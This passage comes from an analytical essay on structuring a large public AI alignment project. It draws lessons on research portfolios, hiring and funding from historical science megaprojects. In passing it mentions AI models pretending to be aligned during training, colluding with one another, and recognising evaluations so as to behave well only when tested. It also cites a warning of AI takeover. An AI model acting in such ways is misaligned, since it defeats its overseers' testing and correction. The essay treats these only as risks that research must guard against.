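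In *Lost Roots*, Lenfle and Loch (2010) contrast this with how project managers now work. In the standard phased method, managers first define the mission and the system, then work through a series of phases, deciding at a "stage gate" after each one whether to continue. The great projects of the 1940s and 1950s set out to do things that were not yet possible, and found solutions through parallel trials and trial and error. Lenfle and Loch trace the change to the 1960s, when the US Defense Department came to value control over flexibility. The phased method suits a railway, whose planners know from the start what they want to build. Alignment researchers are closer to the position of Groves and Oppenheimer, but they also lack an agreed test of success.

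The Manhattan Project's managers had this flexibility partly because of the war. By its end they had spent about $2.2 billion, unadjusted for inflation, with the president's full support and so much secrecy that ordinary politics hardly affected them. In a later chapter, *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, Lenfle and Loch accept that the same methods might not always work today, because projects then had fewer competing interests to satisfy. A legislature may well see three teams working on one problem as wasteful. In an international project, each government would also have a reason to protect its own country's team when the time came to drop one. The Manhattan Project is also a single famous success, so we can't infer from it how often parallel research works.

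### Operation Warp Speed

Operation Warp Speed, a more recent example, had to satisfy regulators and the public. The US government launched it in May 2020 to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), an audit for Congress, describes a portfolio of six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies: messenger RNA, which instructs cells to make a viral protein; a harmless virus that carries similar instructions; and the protein itself.

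The companies began large-scale manufacturing while trials were still under way, and in some cases the government took on the risk of paying for useless doses if a vaccine failed. By 30 January 2021, five candidates had entered the final stage of trials and regulators had authorised two, each about 95 percent effective. Production was slower, and 63.7 million doses had been released by the end of that month. The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, and total investment, including vaccine purchases, was more than $30 billion according to a later Reuters report carried by Rappler.

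The first two successful vaccines both used messenger RNA, which no company had turned into a licensed vaccine before. A cautious committee that could fund only one technology might have picked an older one.

The government also used advance purchases. It agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine, and Pfizer paid for its own development. An advance purchase lets a government encourage an approach without first judging whether it will work. But both sides have to agree on what counts as success, and if a government promised to buy "a working alignment method", there would probably be a long dispute over whether a given method met that description.

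The six candidates were less independent than they looked. All of them trained the immune system to recognise the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If that had been a poor target, the three technologies would probably have failed together.

### How a shared assumption limits a portfolio

Suppose an alignment project funds seven approaches, each with a 10 percent chance of success. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

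1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52 percent.

Now suppose that all seven depend on one assumption, such as that people can judge an AI system's work well enough to train it. There is a 50 percent chance that the assumption is false, in which case every approach fails. If it is true, each approach has a 20 percent chance. Any single approach still has a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to

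0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁷) ≈ 40 percent.

More money helps much less when the approaches share an assumption. With twenty approaches, the chance of at least one success would be 88 percent if they were independent, but 49 percent if they shared the assumption. Adding more approaches could not raise it above 50 percent, the chance that the assumption is true.

If a project has seven approaches that share the assumption, adding an eighth that also shares it would raise the project's chance of success by about 2 percentage points. Adding one that has the same 10 percent chance of working but doesn't need the assumption would raise it by 6. Even with a 4 percent chance of working, the different approach would add slightly more than another that shares the assumption. A funder should therefore sometimes pass over the most promising proposal for one that would fail for different reasons.

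A central body may find it hard to fund several independent approaches. Scherer notes that an organisation running several trials may favour certain broad technical approaches, which makes the trials less independent. A laboratory could fund ten programmes with different names and directors that all rely on the same idea.

### Recognising the approach that worked

In Nelson's model, a prototype test reveals which designs are good. This was nearly true at Los Alamos. *Final Bomb Design*, a history of the laboratory's last preparations, reports that its leaders trusted the uranium gun enough to use it without a full test. They tested the implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. It exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, which left no doubt that it had worked.

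In vaccine trials, researchers gave some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then counted how many in each group fell ill. They also monitored the volunteers for about two months for harmful effects. The trials could not show how long protection would last, but they measured whether the vaccine prevented illness, which was the main thing people wanted from it.

An alignment project would have to choose between methods with much weaker tests. Suppose a test passes every sound method but also 5 percent of unsound ones, and that one method in ten is sound. Out of 1,000 methods, all 100 sound ones pass, and so do 45 of the 900 unsound ones. The share of passing methods that are unsound is

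45 ÷ 145 ≈ 31 percent.

Funding more approaches does not reduce this share, and it raises the chance that at least one unsound method will pass. If all seven approaches in the earlier example are unsound because their shared assumption is false, there is a 30 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁷) that at least one passes the test. The project could then announce that an unsound method works.

A second test with the same error rate would reduce the unsound share from 31 percent to about 2 percent if the two tests' errors were independent. They would not be independent if a model could recognise both as tests and behave well in each. The project therefore needs varied tests as much as varied methods, and a second team of testers with different techniques may be more useful than another approach.

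### How independent current alignment methods are

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment methods by asking which would fail under each of seven conditions:

- Developers will not accept the extra cost or lower performance that the method brings.
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
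- AI systems collude with one another.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely.
- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- What a model learns in alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

The table describes each method and gives the number of conditions under which Dung and Mai expect it to fail.

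| Method | How it works | Failure conditions, out of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates the answers according to written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than its supervisor | 6 |
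| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find patterns inside a model that match concepts such as honesty, and alter them | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks into easier ones for AI assistants, and a model learns from the combined work | 2 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

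The first three methods are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share almost all of their weaknesses, so funding only these would be close to making a single bet. The others are more varied, but every method except Scientist AI depends on how alignment training carries over to new situations. Debate and representation engineering make a promising pair because both would clearly fail only if that training carried over poorly.

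These are tentative judgements based on theory, and the counts give equal weight to minor and fatal weaknesses. The comparison is also inconsistent in places. For example, its table lists iterated amplification as resistant to deception and collusion, but the accompanying discussion suggests it may be prone to both. Scientist AI has only one definite weakness, but it could be decisive. Such systems would probably be much less capable than ordinary ones for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong reason not to use them.

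Dung and Mai argue that well-funded public projects can pursue the expensive methods more easily than companies can, because they face less competitive pressure. This is a good argument for a central project, since companies already have commercial reasons to improve the cheap methods. But it applies only to the research. A public laboratory could perfect Scientist AI and still have to persuade or compel companies to adopt it.

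Some methods might also work together, as the uranium processes did, but combining them adds little protection if they share a flaw. Researchers can apply representation engineering to a model trained with another method, and might use a Scientist AI to check other systems. Debate and iterated amplification are harder to combine with current practice, because they assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process. A project should test combinations early, before teams build their work around different kinds of model.

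### Portfolio rules in the proposals

The European plan puts the most emphasis on variety. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024) calls for "multiple, targeted, research bets" on trustworthy AI, and the centre's later blueprint lists parallel moonshots among the institution's basic requirements. Juijn and colleagues suggested directions ranging from mathematical proofs of safety to systems that imitate human reasoning. These differ more from one another than the companies' main methods do.

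The laboratory would find it hard to maintain a variety of approaches once it began building large models, which is also part of its mission. Ten programmes sharing 200,000 processors equally would have 20,000 each, and any director who wanted a very large training run would have to take processors from the others. Nelson's conditions suggest keeping many approaches going while experiments are small and narrowing the choice before the expensive runs. Oppenheimer redirected Los Alamos in two weeks, but programmes planned to last five to seven years could make it harder to move people and money when the evidence changes.

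Hammond's crash programme could fund several approaches through competitions and separate research organisations, but this wouldn't guarantee money for unpopular ideas. MacAskill's joint AGI project would be the most vulnerable to a shared error, because it would replace rival training runs with a single effort. Hiring several companies would add little variety if they all used the same methods.

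A sponsor could require every programme to name the assumption that would make it fail if false, and limit how much of the budget may depend on any one assumption. It could also reserve a small share, perhaps 5 percent, for approaches that the main committee has rejected, and let outsiders choose among them. The Navy unintentionally did something like this for thermal diffusion. In the European laboratory's budget, 5 percent would be about 1.6 billion euros. Most of it would probably go to ideas that deserved rejection, and the project's leaders would have to defend that spending to auditors every year.

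## How fast a new programme can start, hire and spend

A new body that funds several approaches at once has to find several teams before research can begin. Absorptive capacity is the rate at which a field can turn new money into useful research. A field with low absorptive capacity can still spend a large grant, for example on higher salaries, weaker projects or computers that nobody is ready to use.

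The argument that a central alignment project would arrive too late assumes that AI advances in months, that large institutions take years to set up, and that alignment has too few trained researchers to make good use of much more money, so even a rich institution would grow slowly. It is much stronger against a treaty organisation with its own data centres than against a fund that pays researchers who already have laboratories.

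### Founding times

CERN and ITER, the usual models for an international project, both started slowly. Britain's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, took about a year to get started.

| Institution | First proposal | Formal start | First results | Time from proposal to results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | December 1949 | September 1954 | 1957 (first accelerator) | About 8 years |
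| ITER | November 1985 | October 2007 | 2034 (planned start of operation) | About 49 years |
| UK AI Safety Institute | April 2023 (as a taskforce) | November 2023 | May 2024 (published tests of leading models) | About 1 year |

CERN and ITER needed treaties between governments, and they had to build machines that nobody had built before. The British institute needed a decision by one government, and its staff tested models that companies had already trained. The safety laboratory that Ho and colleagues describe could start in much the same way, with a few members and borrowed models, and negotiate a wider membership later. The European laboratory could not start this way because it would first have to build large data centres. Reddel and Pataki, who support it, call late delivery of infrastructure a chronic problem in the European Union.

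Even one year is a long time in AI. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about tenfold in that time. An institute that designed its tests around the models available at its founding would publish results about models that few people still used. It would do better to develop testing methods that it can apply to each new model.

### How soon the methods are needed

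Whether a year or a decade is too long depends on when companies will deploy systems that current methods cannot make safe, and forecasts of that date vary widely. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'*. If a takeover happened that soon, a treaty organisation that took as long to set up as CERN would come too late to help.

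The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a different milestone, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. The institute polled both groups in April and May, before the advances of the following months.

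These forecasts do not directly contradict each other, because an AI system might seize control before it could do every office job better than people, or it might be able to do all those jobs and never try to seize control. A median is also a poor guide to the early years, since a forecaster whose median is 2050 may still see a real chance of 2030.

A sponsor who is unsure when the methods will be needed can multiply the project's chance of success by the chance that success would come in time. Suppose the sponsor sees a 25 percent chance that the methods will be needed within three years, a 25 percent chance of three to ten years, and a 50 percent chance of later. A project that takes three years to become useful would then have a 75 percent chance of being in time, and one that takes ten years would have a 50 percent chance. A slow start would therefore reduce the project's value but not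 eliminate it, unless the sponsor was nearly certain that the methods would be needed soon.

The loss is somewhat larger than this calculation implies. If AI advances slowly, companies and universities will have decades to develop the same methods without a central project. The project would make the most difference if AI advances quickly, which is when a slow start does the most harm.

### What happened when Congress doubled a research budget

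Once a programme exists, its sponsors may try to make up for lost time by spending heavily. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research, from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Adjusted for the rising cost of biomedical research, the increase was 66 percent, according to *Be Careful What You Wish For* in Issues in Science and Technology.

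The NIH had no difficulty distributing the extra money. In 2003 it made 10,393 awards, compared with 7,080 a year just before its budget increased. Applications grew almost as fast, so about 30 percent still succeeded. The average grant also grew by 23 percent after inflation (Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley, 2015, *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*).

It is much harder to show that the extra money produced extra science. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) found no clear evidence that it did. The number of biomedical papers published by American laboratories rose each year, but no faster than before. Most scientists still believed the money had sped up discovery. The paper could not rule this out, because nobody knows what would have happened without the extra money and a count of papers ignores their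 quality.

Hur and colleagues found that postdocs, researchers in temporary posts after their doctorates, stayed longer in these posts after the increase but did not publish significantly more on average. Foreign postdocs with permanent residence did publish more. These are averages per person, so total output could have risen because there were more postdocs.

Much of the money went into junior posts because laboratories could fill them quickly. The number of postdocs rose rapidly, while the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports that most of the increase came from abroad, because training a new American PhD takes years.

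After growth stopped, the NIH budget fell, and by 2007 it was almost 11 percent below its peak in real terms, but the researchers hired during the boom still needed grants. Between 2003 and 2006, applications for new projects rose from 18,738 to 22,150 while awards fell from 4,526 to 3,612, so the success rate dropped from 24 to 16 percent. Only 8 percent of proposals won funding on their first submission, and revising a rejected one could delay the research by about a year. Issues in Science and Technology suggests that such competition also pushes researchers towards safe, fashionable topics. A portfolio of alignment approaches needs people to work on risky and unfashionable ones too.

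A field can have this problem even if its budget never falls. Freeman and Van Reenen treat the number of researchers as a stock that newcomers add to and departures reduce:

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − *δ*)*K*ₜ₋₁,

where *K*ₜ is the number of researchers in year *t*, *I*ₜ is the number who join that year, and *δ* is the share who leave. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and a tenth of them leave each year. To reach 2,000 in five years, it has to take in about 344 newcomers a year. Once it gets there, it needs only 200 a year to stay the same size, so openings fall by 42 percent. If it takes ten years to double, it needs about 254 newcomers a year, and openings fall by only 21 percent.

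Freeman and Van Reenen therefore recommend gradual growth. They also argue that disruption rises faster than the rate of expansion, so opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. Their advice makes sense if a discovery is worth about as much in ten years as in five. A funder who thinks alignment methods may be needed in three years should accept more waste to move faster, as the American government did with vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. The funder could still protect young researchers by guaranteeing their contracts for some years after growth ends.

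### Computing power at OpenAI

Different alignment programmes have lacked different resources. In July 2023 OpenAI started a team called Superalignment, which aimed to solve within four years the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes a plan to build an automated alignment researcher, roughly as capable as a human one, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work. OpenAI committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that July, spread over four years.

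The team started quickly because many of its members already worked at OpenAI. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. But about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more processors (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). They spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

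OpenAI had also never told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. OpenAI had committed the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment and said that many teams would contribute, so it could have argued that other teams' work counted too. The promise covered only the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If that amount doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

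In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August. Those who left OpenAI did not necessarily leave the field. Leike joined Anthropic, and Sutskever founded his own company.

OpenAI had plenty of computing power, but Superalignment was short of it because product teams wanted the same processors. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share, and he lost it after he voted to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. One source said the shortage had started before the vote. A central project with its own data centre would not have to compete with a company's products. But the European laboratory would also develop applications, so it would have to define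 the share reserved for fundamental research more precisely than OpenAI defined its 20 percent, for example in processor-hours per year.

### A British plan overtaken by better models

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research, had £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme but found that AI was changing faster than its plan. The programme aimed to develop AI that could help run systems such as power grids, with mathematical guarantees about how it would behave. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* offered £18 million of the programme's money to a single organisation for the machine learning research.

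In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the competition for that grant shortly before applications closed. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the leading models had improved faster than he expected. He thought companies would soon produce many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop, and that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA decided to put more effort into software that checks mathematically whether a system does what it should. Dalrymple wanted the first demonstration to be a firewall with a proof that it works.

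This is good evidence for the premise that AI moves faster than funders. Nearly a third of the programme's budget was meant for work that its director came to consider mostly unnecessary. But it is also evidence against the claim that a public body must react slowly, because Dalrymple made the decision after a conversation with two colleagues and a call to ARIA's chief executive. The applicants lost the time they had spent on their proposals, but ARIA avoided paying for research it no longer wanted. Under MacAskill's plan for a joint AGI project, such a change might need the agreement of several governments.

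Dalrymple could be wrong about what companies will produce. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line set of biology programs by itself, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. That is strong evidence that models can do long programming tasks, but weaker evidence that they will soon provide safety guarantees. An advantage of his new plan is that it becomes more useful as models improve, because they can write more of the proofs, whereas better models would have made a specialised model developed with the £18 million obsolete.

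### Eight hundred applications for sixty grants

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the best test of whether researchers outside the companies could use more money. The institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The government announced the awards at the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* reports. That was less than seven months after the launch.

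About one application in 13 succeeded, but the field could not necessarily have used 13 times as much money, because the institute rejected most applications before asking for a full proposal. The 41 that reached the shortlist and failed are better evidence of how much more the field could have used. Funding all of them at the average grant of about £450,000 would have cost another £18 million or so, and some presumably failed for good reasons.

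These sums are far smaller than those planned for a central project. Even if the institute had funded all 800 applications at the average grant, it would have spent about £360 million, a little over 1 percent of the European laboratory's budget. Grants were generally limited to £1 million, and a higher limit would have attracted more ambitious proposals. But the response suggests that ordinary grants could not be used to spend tens of billions on alignment research within three years. A central project could spend that much only by buying a great deal of computing power.

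When the UK AI Security Institute announced the fund's awards, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. The institute later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A university cannot easily make permanent hires with money from a fund that may not return, and the NIH's experience suggests that young researchers suffer most when funding stops.

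The institute itself has found it easier to grow. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It offers them priority access to the leading models, which university researchers with a government grant often lack. Reddel and Pataki also credit the British and American institutes with hiring prominent researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano, who could attract others.

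### How many alignment researchers there are

A rough count in 2025 found about 600 people working full time on technical AI safety and about 500 on policy and other non-technical work. The technical group had been growing by about 21 percent a year. The count relied partly on guesses from organisations' websites and probably missed many company employees who spend part of their time on safety. A better count might be considerably higher, but the field would still be small. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

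The European laboratory would employ 3,000 people, five times the number working in technical safety by the 2025 count. Growing at 21 percent a year, the whole field would take more than eight years to reach that size, so the laboratory would have to hire mostly people who have never worked on alignment. There may be more than 100,000 machine learning researchers in the world, and it would need only about 3 percent of them. OpenAI invited such researchers to join Superalignment because it considered alignment a machine learning problem.

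The main shortage is of people who can supervise. Training fellowships expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their courses in 2026, and many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants, so talented beginners are plentiful. Employers struggle to find senior researchers who can direct others, so they prefer to hire people who need little direction. Suppose 100 of the 600 can each train four newcomers a year. They could train 400 people in the first year, so if a sponsor offered to pay for 2,000, the other 1,600 would have to learn from one another.

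Pay limits how many senior people a public body can attract. The European plan's average of 500,000 euros per person a year is about the size of an average Alignment Project grant. If a laboratory paid at this rate to recruit people who already worked on alignment, much of its budget would go towards moving existing research from one employer to another. Freeman and Van Reenen warn of a similar effect in the short run, when the number of scientists is fixed and more funding raises their wages instead of producing more research. Higher pay could still expand the field by attracting machine learning experts who now work on commercial products.

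### Whether AI can do the research

Supporters of a large project can reply that it will not need thousands of people. If AI agents can do alignment research, a sponsor can buy more of it by renting processors, which takes much less time than training scientists. This was the idea behind Superalignment, and it is still OpenAI's plan. The reply is strongest if AI advances fast enough to make the deadline close, the case that worries people most, because agents that can help should then also arrive soon.

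Current models can do some of the work. The rebuilt biology software is one example, and ARIA now expects AI to make it much faster and cheaper to prove that programs are secure. A small, trusted program can check such a proof automatically. Dalrymple points out that this makes cheating much harder than in ordinary testing, because the proof has to cover every case, not just those the testers thought of.

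Other parts of alignment have no such check, including the design of evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the models' attempts useful. If a researcher needs two days to judge whether an agent's result is sound, that person can accept at most two or three results a week, however many the agents produce. A sponsor who bought more processors would lengthen the queue of results waiting for review.

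Agents could also help with reviewing, but someone would first have to show that they judge reliably. Until then, automation raises absorptive capacity most for proofs, software and experiments with clear scores, and least for deciding whether an experiment measures the right thing. A project that relied on agents would need fewer junior researchers and more processors. It would also need the newest models, because older ones would be worse at research, but the companies that own the newest models would be using them for their own work.

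## What successful science projects did, and what would transfer

Some large science projects have succeeded despite slow starts or rising costs. The Large Hadron Collider found the Higgs boson, the Human Genome Project finished early, Apollo put people on the Moon, and Intelsat, an international organisation, connected the continents by satellite. Supporters of a central AI project cite successes like these and hope to copy what made them work.

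These projects are a biased sample because people remember them for succeeding. If nine out of ten successful projects had a single strong leader, but so did nine out of ten failed projects, the leaders evidently made little difference. A feature is worth copying only if similar projects failed without it, or if there is a good explanation of how it helped.

### CERN and the Large Hadron Collider

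European governments founded CERN by treaty and pay for it jointly. Its Large Hadron Collider (LHC) sends protons around a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva and collides them inside detectors. CERN's Council, on which the member governments sit, approved the machine in 1994. Construction lasted from 1996 to 2008, and in 2012 physicists used the LHC to discover the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964.

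CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* puts the construction cost at 4.3 billion Swiss francs, excluding staff. CERN gives a total of 6.5 billion including its own staff. Both figures omit most of the cost of the detectors, which other institutions paid. Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb give the 1996 estimate as 2.8 billion francs, so the cost of materials rose by more than half, without adjusting for inflation.

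Much of the increase came to light in September 2001, when CERN's managers revealed that they needed 850 million francs on top of a budget of 2.6 billion. Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001) attributes 330 million of this to the magnets, 150 million to outside contractors, 120 million to a computing network and 70 million to a cavern that was hard to dig. The budget had no contingency, and the Council had cut CERN's funding by 900 million francs when it approved the project. The full 850 million is 33 percent of the budget, but CERN's director-general, Luciano Maiani, put the overrun at 18 percent because he counted only items in the original LHC budget.

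CERN found the money largely by cutting other research, delaying the LHC's start and taking longer to repay loans, according to *Changing the culture of big science* (Maiani, 2002). CERN also began earned-value tracking, which compares the money spent with the work completed. Maiani's main lesson was that a large project needs a contingency measured in francs instead of percentages. The previous collider had overrun by a similar percentage, but the LHC cost three times as much, so its overrun in francs was much larger.

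### Why the American collider failed

The Superconducting Super Collider had similar but more severe problems. When Congress cancelled it, it had already cost about $2 billion, roughly half its original estimated price, according to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993).

Riordan, Hoddeson and Kolb, historians of the American machine, think CERN's structure helped the LHC survive. The Council dealt with the 2001 crisis itself, whereas the American managers had to defend their budget in Congress every year. CERN also had one project manager, Lyn Evans, from 1993 until the LHC was complete. The American project had a succession of acting or ineffectual managers until 1992, and its system for controlling costs came too late to save its reputation.

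CERN put the LHC in the tunnel of its previous collider and used the same experienced staff. The Americans started from nothing in Texas, and Riordan (2016) estimates that this added about 2 billion dollars to the cost. They also designed for almost three times the LHC's collision energy. The LHC turned out to be powerful enough to find the Higgs boson, but this was partly luck. If the particle had been much heavier, the American design might now look like the right choice.

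The two machines differed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered most. ITER, the fusion experiment, also has a treaty and a council of governments. Nobody has cancelled it, but it is about 16 years late. Treaty funding therefore seems to protect a project from cancellation but not from delay.

### Experiments that check each other

The LHC's experiments are separate organisations with their own funding. Two of them, ATLAS and CMS, search for many of the same particles with different equipment, partly so that each can verify the other's results. According to Symmetry's *Higgs-like particle*, both saw strong signs of the Higgs boson in June 2012 but tried to keep their data from each other until presenting it in July. This duplication is fairly cheap, because all the LHC's detectors together cost about 1.5 billion francs, compared with 3.8 billion for the machine they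 share.

Grannis and Montgomery (2023), in *Motivation for Two Detectors at a Particle Physics Collider*, give examples of such checks from the Tevatron, an earlier American collider. In 2011 an experiment called CDF saw what looked like a new particle. Its rival DØ, the Tevatron's second experiment, followed the same procedure and found nothing. DØ made mistakes too. In 2008 it announced a particle with a mass that two other experiments later contradicted, and it eventually conceded that physicists should disregard the result, although it had never found the error. Grannis and Montgomery both worked on DØ, so they have some interest in showing that second experiments are useful, but the corrections are a matter of record.

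Two teams inside one organisation are a weaker check. *ILC Reference Design Report Volume 4* (2007), part of a plan for another collider, explains that members of a collaboration want to reach a common answer, which limits how independent its teams can be. *Science Requirements and Detector Concepts for the Electron-Ion Collider* (2021) recommends that two detectors use different technologies, so that the same fault does not skew both results.

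### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA. It was expected to cost 3 billion dollars and finish in 2005. According to the *Human Genome Project FAQ* from NHGRI, the American institute that led the work, it finished more than two years early and cost the US National Institutes of Health about 2.7 billion dollars at 1991 prices. The annual figures in the Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* cover both American agencies involved and add up to 3.8 billion dollars from 1988 to 2003, not adjusted for inflation. The project was therefore roughly on budget, but perhaps not under it.

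The 2003 sequence covered more than 90 percent of the genome, about as much as the technology could read, according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project*. Other scientists published the rest in 2022.

Anyone could measure the Human Genome Project's progress by counting the DNA letters sequenced, and a second laboratory could check a stretch of DNA by reading it again. The project's scientists practised on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a worm, and ran pilot projects on human DNA before sequencing it at full scale. The cost of reading each letter fell steeply during this time, so they did most of the sequencing after it had become cheap.

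The project's leaders also had to stop laboratories from hoarding data. Biologists normally released data only when they published a paper. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the leaders agreed to put new sequences in public databases within 24 hours. Formal policies were in place by early 1998 (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*). Another of the Bermuda Principles required laboratories to announce in advance what they intended to sequence, which made it easier to avoid accidentally sequencing the same DNA twice (yourgenome, *How did the Human Genome Project make science more accessible?*).

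In 1998 a new company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome faster with a different method. The public project brought its own schedule forward, and in June 2000 the two announced their drafts together. Celera could use the data the public project released every day, while the public project had no such access to Celera's.

The Human Genome Project succeeded in large part because its target was to sequence the genome, not to cure disease. Biologists already knew how to read DNA when the project began, and mainly needed to do it faster and more cheaply. Many supporters hoped the sequence would lead to cures, but those took much longer. If Congress had asked for cures by 2005, the same research would have counted as a failure, much as the war on cancer did when it missed its deadline.

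### Apollo

In April 1961, two days after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the resulting report recommended a Moon landing and a global satellite communications system. Kennedy proposed both to Congress in May.

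Apollo's goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him home safely before the end of the 1960s. NASA did so in July 1969, after spending more than 20 billion dollars at the prices of the time. Its managers wrote down how each part of the spacecraft had to fit the others, and required approval for any change that might affect the fit. These controls did not prevent a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967.

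NASA later used similar management methods on the space shuttle, which never came close to the low costs and frequent flights the agency had promised. Good systems management was therefore not enough on its own. The shuttle had a tighter budget than Apollo and had to serve scientists, the military and commercial customers, so Apollo's money and single purpose probably mattered a great deal.

A project with a clear end state can also lose support once it reaches that state. Political support for Apollo faded after astronauts reached the Moon, and NASA cancelled the last planned landings. An alignment project that announced success could likewise lose its funding while companies kept building models that needed new safety work.

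### Intelsat

Intelsat owned and managed the satellite system that Kennedy had proposed. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries signed an interim agreement in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the system reached every continent in 1969. COMSAT, the American company that managed it, had raised $200 million from investors, or about $2 billion in today's dollars.

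The interim agreement saved time because it let the members postpone their disagreements. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If the members could not agree on a budget or a launch within 60 days, the additional votes required fell to 8.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that much, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not prevent it. In exchange for its early control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 percent and took the management away from COMSAT.

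Intelsat is better evidence about diplomacy than about research. American engineers had launched a communications satellite in 1958, and COMSAT ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the members signed the agreement. Intersputnik, a Soviet rival, stayed small, but probably not because of its voting rules, since most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic.

A few governments could start an alignment laboratory quickly under an interim agreement like Intelsat's and settle wider membership later. They could also copy Intelsat's contract rule, which gave members' companies work in proportion to the members' investment only if the companies' price and quality were competitive. ITER's members, by contrast, divided much of the manufacturing among themselves. Intelsat's voting system matters mainly for a project like MacAskill's, which would decide how to use powerful AI. Forethought notes that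 the United States may be less willing to give up control later if it expects its lead in AI to grow.

### A measurable target

In *We Need a Human Genome Project for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Coral argues that the genome project has more to teach about using a revolutionary technology for public benefit than nuclear weapons do. In Coral's view, a letter in which AI executives compared the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons made headlines but did not steer policy in a helpful direction. This is a reasonable case for cooperation and public purpose, but like other recent enthusiasm for the genome project as a model for AI, it has little to do with the project's target. An alignment project would also need a target toward which progress can be counted.

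The nearest equivalent to sequencing the human genome might be a complete account of what each part of an AI model does. That account could become outdated sooner, because companies replace their models within months, whereas human DNA changes so little between generations that the 2003 sequence is still useful. It could also be harder to check. A second laboratory can reread a letter of DNA, but two researchers may disagree about whether an explanation of a model is correct.

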